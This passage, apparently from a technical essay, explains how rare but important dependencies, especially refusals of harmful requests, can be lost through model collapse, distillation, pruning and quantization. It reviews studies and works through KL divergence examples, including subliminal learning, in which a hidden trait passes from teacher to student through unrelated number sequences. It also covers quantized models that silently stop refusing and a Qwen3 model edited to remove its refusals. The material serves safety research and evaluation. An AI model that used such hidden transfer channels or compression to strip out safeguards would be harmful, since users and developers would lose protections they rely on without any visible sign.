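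Tails can disappear even if every model fits its data perfectly. An event with a probability below 1/M appears less than once, on average, in a sample of M. If it fails to appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Suppose each model of the plant learns from 50,000 hours generated by the model before it, and the first learns from 50,000 real hours. The chance that the combination of light and disaster has disappeared then grows as follows:

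| Generation | Chance that the combination has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The light comes on in about 50 hours of each sample, so it will almost certainly still be there after ten generations. The link disappears long before the light does, so later models treat the light as harmless.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token) from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block in the collection, and trained the next generation on this generated text. They ran the experiment five times.

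They report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when they kept none of the original text, but only a minor loss when they mixed in a random 10% of it at each generation. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in various colours.

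The experiment shows that errors can build up quickly, but it does not isolate the loss of tails caused by sampling, because the models wrote their text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out improbable ones from the start. Developers also rarely replace all their real data with the output of a single small model.

Later researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they mean different things by "collapse." *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature. Under one, any increase in expected loss counts as collapse. Under another, a model has collapsed if it handles common cases but fails on rare ones, which can happen with little change in expected loss.

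*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that in a single round of large-scale training, the right mixture of natural and artificial text could do more good than harm, but artificial text in the style of textbooks produced patterns like those of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that repeated training on mixtures is safe only while the share of artificial data stays below a task-dependent limit. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing evidence that at sufficient scale, about 1% artificial data can be enough to change how performance improves with more data. It also warns that languages with little real text are especially vulnerable.

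Another proposal is to add each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) traces this idea to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others. Accumulation preserves any record of a disaster with the light on in the original sample from the plant, but if there is none, only new observations can supply one. Suppose a tenth of each generation's 50,000 hours were newly recorded at the plant and the rest came from the previous model. The combination could then reappear, but in the long run it would still be absent from about two-thirds of the samples, compared with 37% if all the hours were real.

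## What distillation loses

Distillation also trains one model on the output of another, but the student usually gets the teacher's probability for every possible next token as well as the text. It can therefore learn from a single example of a context that the teacher would give a warning there 1% of the time. If it saw only sampled text, it would need about a hundred examples to see the warning once.

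### One round of distillation

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, separate two choices that developers often make together: who writes the training text, and which divergence compares the models. One round goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt from a training set.
2. Have one of the models write a continuation. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes it, and in on-policy distillation the student does.
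3. At each position in the continuation, compute both models' probabilities for the next token, given the same preceding text.
4. Compute the forward or reverse KL between them, and add up the results over all positions.
5. Adjust the student's parameters slightly to reduce the total, treating the text as fixed.

The model that generates the training text determines how often each context contributes to the loss. Suppose that, in a given context, 1% of the teacher's continuations contain a warning, which always begins with the word "Caution". If the teacher generates the text, the student is trained on those warnings in full. If the student generates the text and gives "Caution" a probability of one in a million, it almost never reaches the rest of the warning, so it gets almost no training on it. However, this second approach, called on-policy distillation, also trains the student to continue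 after its own mistakes.

### One warning under two divergences

Suppose that in some context the teacher gives the warning a probability of 1% and the student gives it one in a million. With all other replies grouped together, the forward KL is about 0.082 nats, as it was for the model that put a 1% risk of disaster at one in a million. The reverse KL is

0.000001 ln(0.000001/0.01) + 0.999999 ln(0.999999/0.99) ≈ 0.010 nats.

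If the student's probability fell to zero, the forward KL would become infinite, while the reverse KL would stay at 0.010. Dropping a reply with teacher probability p raises the reverse KL by at most −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small.

The updates differ far more than the penalties. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, compare the gradients with respect to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the teacher gives the token probability p and the student gives it q, the gradients are:

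| Direction | Gradient | Value for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | q − p | −0.01 |
| Reverse KL | q ( ln(q/p) − D(Q\|\|P) ) | −0.0000092 |

A negative gradient means training raises the logit. Reverse KL's gradient is about 1,100 times weaker here because it is proportional to the student's probability for the warning. If the student already gave the warning a probability of 0.9%, the two gradients would be nearly equal, at about −0.001. Reverse KL can therefore preserve a warning that the student already gives, but it does little to restore one the student has almost lost.

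### When the student cannot match the teacher

Zucchet and Linderman show that the two directions of KL divergence lead to nearly the same updates when the student is close to the teacher, so the choice matters mainly when the two are further apart. Suppose, for example, that one context in ten is dangerous, and the teacher warns with probability 90% in dangerous contexts and 0.1% in the others. The student is too small to distinguish the two kinds of context, so it must warn with the same probability in both.

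| | Probability of a warning | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% in danger, 0.1% otherwise | 0.040 nats |
| Student, forward KL | 9.1% everywhere | 0.305 nats |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.25% everywhere | 0.017 nats |

Both students lose the link between danger and warning. The forward KL student gives as many warnings as the teacher overall, but most of them come when there is no danger. The reverse KL student gives hardly any, because minimizing reverse KL averages the teacher's log odds, and the safe contexts dominate that average.

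The forward result illustrates a theorem by Zucchet and Linderman, which states that at a local optimum of forward KL, a student with the usual output layer has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining KL divergence. In the example, the remaining 0.265 nats is the mutual information between the context and the warning. Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but in a simple simulated model it raised entropy once the student had too many contexts to fit or the teacher's probabilities were too spread out.

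They then used three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as teachers for a student with 600 million parameters, training it on mathematics problems. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the training text. Changing which model wrote the text had an effect two to three times smaller than changing the direction of the KL. They ran each setting only once, but the results agree with the theory.

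A student model with lower entropy can give better answers. When Luong and colleagues distilled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter one, reverse KL scored 27.3 on average for overlap with reference answers, compared with 25.7 for forward KL. But reverse KL produced less diverse text, with a share of distinct two-word sequences of 0.600, compared with 0.755 for forward KL. The student's average confidence was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, which was higher than its teacher's.

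They trace part of this overconfidence to how reverse KL treats the tokens other than the target, meaning the correct next token. Let qₘ be the student's probability for the target. The divergence splits into two parts:

D(Q||P) = (divergence on target versus everything else) + (1 − qₘ) × (divergence among the other tokens)

The student can shrink the last term by becoming more confident in the target, without learning the alternatives any better. At a confidence of 0.99, errors among the alternatives are weighted by only 0.01. Luong and colleagues replace the factor 1 − qₘ with a constant, 0.5 in their main experiments. At the same confidence, this gives those errors 50 times as much weight. The change raised the Qwen3 score to 27.7, but the share of distinct two-word sequences rose only from 0.601 to 0.622, leaving most of the gap in variety with forward KL. Variety is also only indirect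 evidence that a student has kept a rare warning, because varied wording can still omit it.

### Comparing only the likeliest tokens

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for all of them takes a lot of computation. Developers often compare only the k most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) shows that this discards the tail probability, the total given to all other tokens. Suppose the teacher puts 98% of its probability on the k tokens and the student puts only 40% there, but both divide it among those tokens in the same proportions. After rescaling, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero.

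Under the rescaled objective, tokens outside the list (the tail) get no gradient, and the gradients inside it add up to zero, so nothing directly lowers the tail's probability when it is too high. Huang and Wei tested this with k = 16 and on-policy reverse KL, with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student's tail probability grew to about 0.6 during training. As the student chose unlikely tokens more often, it more often reached texts where the teacher was uncertain too.

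The proposed remedy is to add one artificial token to the list, whose probability is the total probability of the tail. The divergence in the 98% and 40% example then becomes 1.68 nats. In the experiment, the student's tail probability stayed near zero with this token. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 77.9% with the token and 68.8% without it. On a test of science questions, accuracy was 76.3% with the token and 23.1% without it. The benefit was much smaller when the student started close to the teacher.

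The added token restores the size of the tail but not its contents. Suppose the teacher puts 98% on the list, 1% on a warning outside it and 1% on typing errors. The student matches the list exactly but gives the warning one in a million and puts the rest of its tail on typing errors:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Forward KL over all tokens | 0.085 nats |
| Reverse KL over all tokens | 0.014 nats |
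| Listed tokens only, rescaled | 0 |
| Listed tokens plus a tail token | 0 |

A token with a probability of 1% will often be among the teacher's 16 most likely. But some methods list the student's most likely tokens instead, and that list would omit a warning to which the student now assigns almost no probability.

Huang and Wei also offer a correction that uses the token the student sampled whenever it falls outside the list. On average, this recovers the full reverse KL. It raised average accuracy on mathematics by 0.8 points for one pair of models and by 0.03 for another. The contents of the tail evidently mattered little for those tests, but this doesn't show that they matter little for a warning that no test problem requires.

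### Losses outside the headline score

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) generalizes this concern. Developers usually call distillation successful when the student nearly matches the teacher on a main score such as accuracy. Wang points out that the student may still not match the teacher on abilities the score leaves out, such as knowing when to refuse or expressing the right amount of doubt. Finding such a loss requires comparing the models on a "stress distribution", a set of inputs on which the ability matters. For the plant operator, that would be the hours with the warning light on.

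Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a short statement of which abilities matter for the intended use, how the researchers tested them, what the student lost and why the loss is acceptable. One objection is that this requires too much measurement. Wang answers that a low-risk use may need only a brief statement, and that researchers should at least name relevant losses they did not measure. Another objection, which Wang accepts, is that some of a student's differences from its teacher may be improvements.

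The argument is logically sound, but it cannot establish how common or serious these losses are. The paper reports no new experiments, and it describes its checklist of 50 papers as representative, not systematic. The case for concern in practice depends on the studies the paper cites.

#### Rare and difficult classes

*Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers trained by distillation with the same networks trained on correct labels alone. In the results below, the teacher and student had the same design. The long-tailed data sets have many classes with only a few examples each.

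| Data set | Change in average accuracy | Change on hardest classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 points | −2.6 (ten classes) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +3.3 (one class) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | +2.2 | −1.5 (one class) |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | +1.9 | +4.4 (one class) |

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, distillation also lowered accuracy by about two points on the ten rarest classes. But the hardest class in long-tailed CIFAR-10 improved, so rarity alone does not predict harm. Lukasik and colleagues found that the teacher was often confidently wrong about the classes that suffered, and that the student learned much of this misplaced confidence. The harm here came from copying the teacher's errors, not from a divergence that ignores a rare relationship, so a closer match would not have helped.

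In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) tested whether distillation changes accuracy on individual classes by more than the overall change would suggest. In one ImageNet experiment, the teacher's and student's accuracy differed significantly on 314 of 1,000 classes. The highest share in any of their experiments was 41%. Only 77 classes differed between the distilled student and a model of the same size trained without a teacher, and about 50 would differ by chance at a 5% significance threshold. Much of the difference from the teacher may therefore come from the student's smaller size. The counts also include classes that improved.

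Those figures are for a temperature of 2. Developers divide the logits by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely answers count for more. If the warning and one other reply were the only options, a temperature of 4 would raise the teacher's probability of the warning from 1% to 24% and the student's from one in a million to 3%. The forward KL would rise from 0.082 to 0.31 nats. At a temperature of 5, the number of classes that differed from the teacher fell from 314 to 218. Moderately higher temperatures also reduced differences in treatment between demographic groups, sometimes below the teacher's level.

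#### Confidence and refusal

Wang cites research on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, to argue that students do not automatically inherit it. Two results mentioned earlier are indirectly relevant. In Luong and colleagues' experiment, the reverse KL student was more confident than its teacher. In long-tailed CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues found that the student had higher log loss than the teacher in all ten groups of classes, even where it was more accurate. Neither result is a full test of calibration, but both show that confidence can change while the main score improves. Such a change can reverse the decision of someone who acts only when a risk passes a threshold.

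*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models refuse harmful requests in several languages by training them on a teacher's answers. The training made them less safe, which the paper attributes to borderline examples, weaknesses inherited from the teacher and the loss of earlier training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage, and two models ended up safer than before distillation, though their reasoning still got worse. The students learned from written answers and not from full probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about the choice of divergence. It does show that the choice of examples can matter a great deal, even when every example is about safety.

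### When the divergence does register safety

In another safety experiment, safety-related tokens accounted for a disproportionately large share of the KL divergence. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of self-distillation in which one model is both teacher and student. Only the teacher receives extra instructions about refusing harmful requests. The student writes the text, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

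About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence. Liu and colleagues sorted these high-divergence tokens by comparing each model's top-ranked token at that position. They counted three classes as safety-critical: turns towards refusal, such as "But" where the student ranked "The" first; shifts from doing the task to examining it, such as "check" instead of "make"; and words about risk, such as "illegal". These classes made up 29% of the high-divergence tokens and 48.3% of their divergence. Per token, they contributed 2.3 times as much divergence as the other high-divergence tokens.

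Over whole responses during training, the safety-critical tokens made up about 1.5% of all tokens and 7.3% of the divergence. That 7.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, which imply a share of about 39% (48.3% of 80%). In both measurements, however, these tokens' share of the divergence was well above their share of all tokens.

Most of the training signal still went to tokens that weren't safety-critical, which made the model less safe. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on all tokens produced safe responses to 86.1% of harmful requests on average. Training only on the safety-critical tokens raised this to 91.2%, using about 7 tokens per example instead of 473. The full method can also make a model too cautious. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the safety score from 75.6% to 96.1% compared with ordinary self-distillation, but it also raised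 refusals of harmless requests from 5.4% to 14.6%.

The setup favours safety tokens because the teacher differs from the student only in its instructions to refuse. In ordinary distillation the two models also differ in knowledge, skill and style, and these differences compete with safety for the same updates. Liu and colleagues give good evidence that KL divergence can detect a safety-related difference when the training prompts bring it out, but they do not show that it would do so for a danger that few prompts mention.

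### Faint traits that students inherit

Some traits pass from teacher to student even when the training text seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers began to prefer owls, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations. The vector changes the teacher's answers about animals and slightly shifts its choice of numbers. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector because it helps predict them, and so the student also acquires the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated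 the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

The shift in the numbers is a slight dependency, but it survives distillation. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens per sequence carried about 67% of the signal for a preference for owls. The signal in one sequence is weak, but Blank and colleagues trained on 10,000 sequences. The gradients contained a small component that consistently pointed in the same direction, so it could build up while unrelated errors tended to cancel. A dependency that appears only in rare contexts doesn't get this repetition unless someone provides it.

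However, subliminal learning occurs under narrow conditions. It works most reliably when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible with a broad range of prompts. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. It occurred only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and was strongest when that set was of intermediate size.

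The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a student named wolves as its favourite animal 50% of the time when the system prompt (the standing instructions before each conversation) was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, it did so 13% of the time, not far above the 9% before training. So a developer cannot count on this channel to carry a useful warning. But the students trained on numbers and their answers about animals changed, which shows that a developer cannot judge what a student has learned from its divergence on the training prompts alone.

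In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) studied how much students generally inherit from their teachers. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared distilled students with models trained normally, without a teacher, and with models distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. The students with fake teachers often improved most in accuracy and loss, so a better score does not prove that a student learned anything from its teacher.

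Real students sometimes resembled their teachers more than the controls did, though often only slightly. Where the resemblance was substantial, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. This may be partly because two accurate models already agree on most questions the teacher gets right, so agreement there has little room to rise, while they can be wrong in many different ways. Even so, the effect is a problem for safety. Mason-Williams and colleagues deliberately gave a teacher a specific error and found that distillation could reliably pass it on.

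### Which dependencies get through

These results suggest that slight dependencies are more likely to survive distillation than those that matter only in rare contexts. A slight shift throughout the training text produces the same small correction repeatedly, whereas a rare-context dependency produces a correction only when that context appears in the text and the comparison includes the tokens that express the dependency.

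Suppose a teacher model that advises the plant operator has learned what the warning light means, and a developer distils it using records of ordinary hours. The light is off in all of these records, so neither forward nor reverse KL compares the models' answers when it is on. A student that started as a copy of the teacher might still keep what the teacher learned about the light, because nothing in the records contradicts it. A student that started without that knowledge would have to learn it indirectly from the teacher's other answers.

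If the developer adds prompts with the light on, the result also depends on how often the teacher gives the warning. When the teacher answers "shut down" 99% of the time, both divergences heavily penalise a student that almost never says so and push it towards the right answer. If the teacher mentions the danger only 1% of the time, forward KL over all tokens pushes the student to learn the warning much more strongly than reverse KL does. The student still needs enough capacity to tell when the light is on, or it will learn to give the warning at the wrong times.

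None of the experiments described above tested whether a student keeps a rare, high-stakes relationship that its teacher learned. The closest evidence comes from experiments on rare image classes and refusals, where errors inherited from the teacher and the choice of examples did at least as much damage as the divergence.

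## What pruning and quantization lose

Developers can also shrink a model without training a student. Pruning deletes some of the model's weights, or whole attention heads and layers, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. The smaller model starts with everything the original learned, so it can keep a rare warning that no training example mentions, but the warning can also disappear without anyone noticing because the usual tests seldom cover it.

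### Removing and rounding weights

The simplest way to prune a model is to delete the weights closest to zero. The simplest way to quantize it is to round each group of weights to evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2ᵇ values, and the gap between them is

(largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

If the weights in a group run from −0.3 to 0.3, a 4-bit code has sixteen values 0.04 apart, so rounding changes no weight by more than 0.02. If one weight in the group is 3, the gap between values grows to 0.22, and all the other weights are rounded to one of only four values.

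More careful methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample texts through the model and use the results to decide how to round. They try to keep each layer's output close to the original. If W holds a layer's weights and W′ the rounded ones, the error to minimize is roughly the average of

‖Wx − W′x‖²

over the inputs x that the sample texts produce. Like KL divergence, this average counts an input by how often it occurs and ignores what depends on the output. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that such an error gives no signal when a model's behaviour becomes less safe. Pruning carries a similar risk, according to the survey *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026). Safety training is a tiny part of the overall training objective, so a pruning algorithm can mistake the weights that matter for safety for redundant ones.

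Developers then check the compressed model, most often by its perplexity on ordinary text or its scores on standard tasks. Perplexity is a weaker check than KL divergence. If the text has distribution F, the original model is P and the compressed model is Q, the change in log loss is

D(F||Q) − D(F||P)

The original model P and the compressed model Q can have the same perplexity even when they disagree about many tokens, because perplexity only measures how well a model predicts the text on average. Accuracy has the same weakness. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues examined which examples a network gets wrong after compression, which average accuracy does not show. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. If 5% of answers change each way, accuracy stays the same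 but 10% of answers have flipped. The paper also found that KL divergence from the original model correlates well with flips.

Some developers therefore also report KL. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls it more dependable than perplexity or question-answering scores, which can be too noisy to show the small losses typical of 4-bit models. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested kept its original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. Those tests covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval, but did not check whether the models still refused harmful requests.

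### An audit of refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether developers can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats included 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ and a range of GGUF formats, which people commonly use to run models on their own computers. The quality tests compared the model's text with reference answers on tasks such as summarizing and coding. The safety tests included harmful requests that the model should refuse.

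In nine combinations, quality improved or fell by less than 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. Refusals fell most in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, even though its main quality score rose by 8.5 points.

| Format | Models tested | Quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
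|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The milder formats, including Q5_K_M, showed no hidden failure. The size of some failures depends on how refusals are counted. The largest fall was 68 points on the audit's main measure, but no change was above 57 points by the AI judge's count. The one Q3_K_S failure was a fall of 13.6 points on the main measure, but no change in that format was above 8.2 points by the judge's count. The large AWQ and GPTQ failures appear on both measures.

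The quality tasks gave the model little reason to refuse, so they could barely measure a change in refusals. In three of the six models, refusals of harmful requests tended to rise with the main quality score across formats, and in the other three they tended to fall. Each correlation is based on only a few formats, but together they make a general rule linking quality to safety unlikely.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, compared six models at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, and found that the share of harmful answers to 313 forbidden requests never changed by more than 3 percentage points. One model was a version of Qwen3 whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals. At 4 bits it gave slightly fewer harmful answers, perhaps because rounding partly erased the edit. If so, rounding can undo a slight change to the weights whether that change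 made the model safer or more dangerous.

### Compressing the cache

As a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. In long conversations this KV cache takes up most of the memory, so operators often quantize the cache but not the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested the effect on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 520 harmful requests and counted how many it refused before quantization but complied with afterward.

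| Model and cache precision | Perplexity relative to the original | Original refusals lost | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 3 bits | 1.20 | 1.2% | 98.1% → 97.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26 | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 1.5 | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8 | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
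| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.1 | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6,900 | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize Mistral-7B, which stopped refusing about 50 requests, or 15.2% of those it had refused before, although its log loss rose by only about 0.03 nats per token. It also began refusing about 44 others, so its overall refusal rate barely changed. The change in behaviour is still real, since the model lost only 2.7% of its refusals with an 8-bit cache. Whether the new refusals make up for the lost ones depends on how harmful the requests were, which the count doesn't measure.

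The largest losses came with very large increases in perplexity, so an ordinary perplexity check would have caught them. The middle of the table is better evidence that perplexity is a poor guide to refusals. Mistral-Small and Yi had similar increases in perplexity, but the refusal rate fell by 1 point in one and 17 points in the other. Llama kept nearly all its refusals even though its perplexity rose almost fivefold, but it also refused 30% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 8%.

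Four of the eleven models, including the one with 72 billion parameters, lost less than 1% of their refusals with a 4-bit cache. There was no single safe number of bits. In vLLM, a program companies use to serve models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one standard 8-bit format and 7.1% with another.

### Why refusals might be fragile

The explanation that Xu and colleagues propose starts from earlier findings that a few directions in a model's activations control refusal. Let the energy of a direction be the average squared size of the activations along it. Define

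α = (average energy of the refusal directions) / (average energy of all directions)

If rounding adds noise with energy σ² to every direction, each direction's signal-to-noise ratio is its energy divided by σ², so the ratio for the refusal directions is α times the average. Suppose there are 4,000 directions with an average energy of 1, and the refusal direction and the noise in each direction both have an energy of 0.01. The signal is then 100 times as strong as the noise on average, but only equal to it in the refusal direction. Deleting that direction would remove 0.00025% of the total energy.

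If α is between 0.001 and 0.01, refusal would be 100 to 1,000 times as sensitive to noise as the average direction. Xu and colleagues argue that this would explain the gap between perplexity and refusals. Their argument shows how an average can miss such damage, but it doesn't prove that refusal directions have so little energy in every model.

Rounding error also depends on which values share a grid. Each position in a key or value list is a channel, and a few channels have a much wider range of values than the rest. If all channels share one grid, the widest channel sets the gap between grid values, just as the single large weight did above. Giving each channel its own grid cuts the squared rounding error of the refusal-related channels by 99% if their range is a tenth of the widest, but hardly helps if they are the widest channels.

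Tests on quantized weights give this kind of explanation less support. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction before and after quantization and found it almost unchanged in every model, including those that had stopped refusing. Changes in first-token uncertainty and in confidence did not identify the failures either. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but the ratio was no higher in the models that failed. These results don't rule out the mechanism in cached activations, where the noise enters at a different point, but they make it risky to replace a test of behaviour with a simple internal measurement.

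### Repairing the damage

The repair that Xu and colleagues propose needs no retraining and takes about 35 minutes of computing on a graphics processor per model:

1. Quantize one layer's cache at a time and count the lost refusals, to find which layers are sensitive.
2. At the most sensitive layer, compare a shared grid with a separate grid for each channel.
3. If separate grids prevent most of the losses, use one grid for every 64 channels throughout the model. If they don't, keep the most sensitive layers at full precision. Some models need both.

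For Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the first two layers at full precision cut the share of refusals lost from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Protecting two layers chosen by an attention-based method left the loss at 88.9%. For Gemma with a 2-bit cache, finer grids cut the loss from 91.8% to 2.7%. Mistral-7B improved less, from 15.2% to 7.3%. The repairs for Qwen and Gemma probably restored much more than refusal, since both models' perplexity had also risen drastically, so they only partly support the refusal-direction explanation.

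Similar repairs exist for weights. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that looks for the parts of a network that matter for refusal and leaves them unpruned. When an ordinary method pruned 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model failed to refuse 35.3% of the requests it should have refused. With this method, the figure was 21.6%. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* adds a term for safe behaviour to the quantization objective.

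Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, found that heavy pruning could make models that control household devices refuse ordinary commands, so more refusals are not always an improvement. A repair has to preserve the model's ability to refuse harmful requests while carrying out harmless ones, and testing this requires both kinds of request.

### Measuring divergence and refusal together

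The audit and the cache study measured text quality and perplexity, so they don't show that KL divergence would have missed the same failures. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because it measured the log loss of quantized models on the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. If the original model had sampled those replies at random, the average increase in loss would estimate the forward KL on those prompts. But the original model always picked its most likely token, so the figures are only a rough substitute.

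Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, the models answered prompts written to get around their safety training. In the other, they had to continue a harmful reply from its first eight tokens.

| Model and rounding | Test | Increase in log loss per token | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, half the 4-bit error | Own reply | 0.005 nats | −5.8 points |
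| Llama-3.2-3B, standard 4-bit | Own reply | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard 4-bit | Continued reply | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 (another 4-bit format) | Continued reply | 0.265 | −0.7 |

The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any 8-bit version. Llama complied less often after quantization, but its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

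To test whether the size of the rounding error was enough to cause these changes, Kaya added random errors of the same size to the weights. These changed compliance by about 1 point or less on average. Reversing the sign of the real error pushed behaviour the other way, although neither reversed effect was significant by itself. So errors of the same size can make a model more compliant, less compliant or neither, depending on how the individual weights round.

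The change at 0.005 nats is less surprising than it looks. If that figure were the KL divergence at the one token where the model decides whether to refuse, Pinsker's inequality would still let the probability of refusing move by 5 points. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found the same square-root relationship across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the model's top-ranked token changes is roughly

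κ √(KL divergence)

where κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats, the level at which benchmark accuracy had stayed intact, this implies a different top choice at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves that share, as in the earlier example of a small shift in a common risk.

Most of these changes occur on questions where the original model did not strongly favor one answer. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and that those questions accounted for 86% of the decisions that a 4-bit version changed. Only 11 answers changed among the 18,125 questions on which the original gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.9. Mild quantization should therefore usually preserve a refusal that the original strongly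 favored, but it may change one that was only slightly favored.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether the changes do any harm. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that had the same divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found the same problem in 69 quantized versions of two larger models. Across all versions, higher divergence clearly went with lower benchmark scores. But among the versions close to the original, which most people would choose from, divergence was not significantly related to scores. It still tracked how many answers changed, but not whether they got better or worse. The researchers' company, ByteShape, publishes its own quantized models. None of the benchmarks tested refusal.

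The choice of test text may matter even more than the choice of measure. Suppose compression lowers the probability that a model begins a refusal from 99% to 1% and changes nothing else. The divergence is 4.5 nats at the first token of the reply, but 0.023 nats per token when averaged over a refusal of 200 tokens. If only one text in a thousand contains a harmful request, and all the texts are equally long, the average falls to 0.00002 nats, far below the 0.01 at which accuracy stayed intact. The average would be close to zero on encyclopedia articles, which are a common choice of test text.

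Software can also mismeasure the divergence when its true value is this small. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, understated the average divergence of one 8-bit model by 19%. With one setting, the function returned exactly zero.

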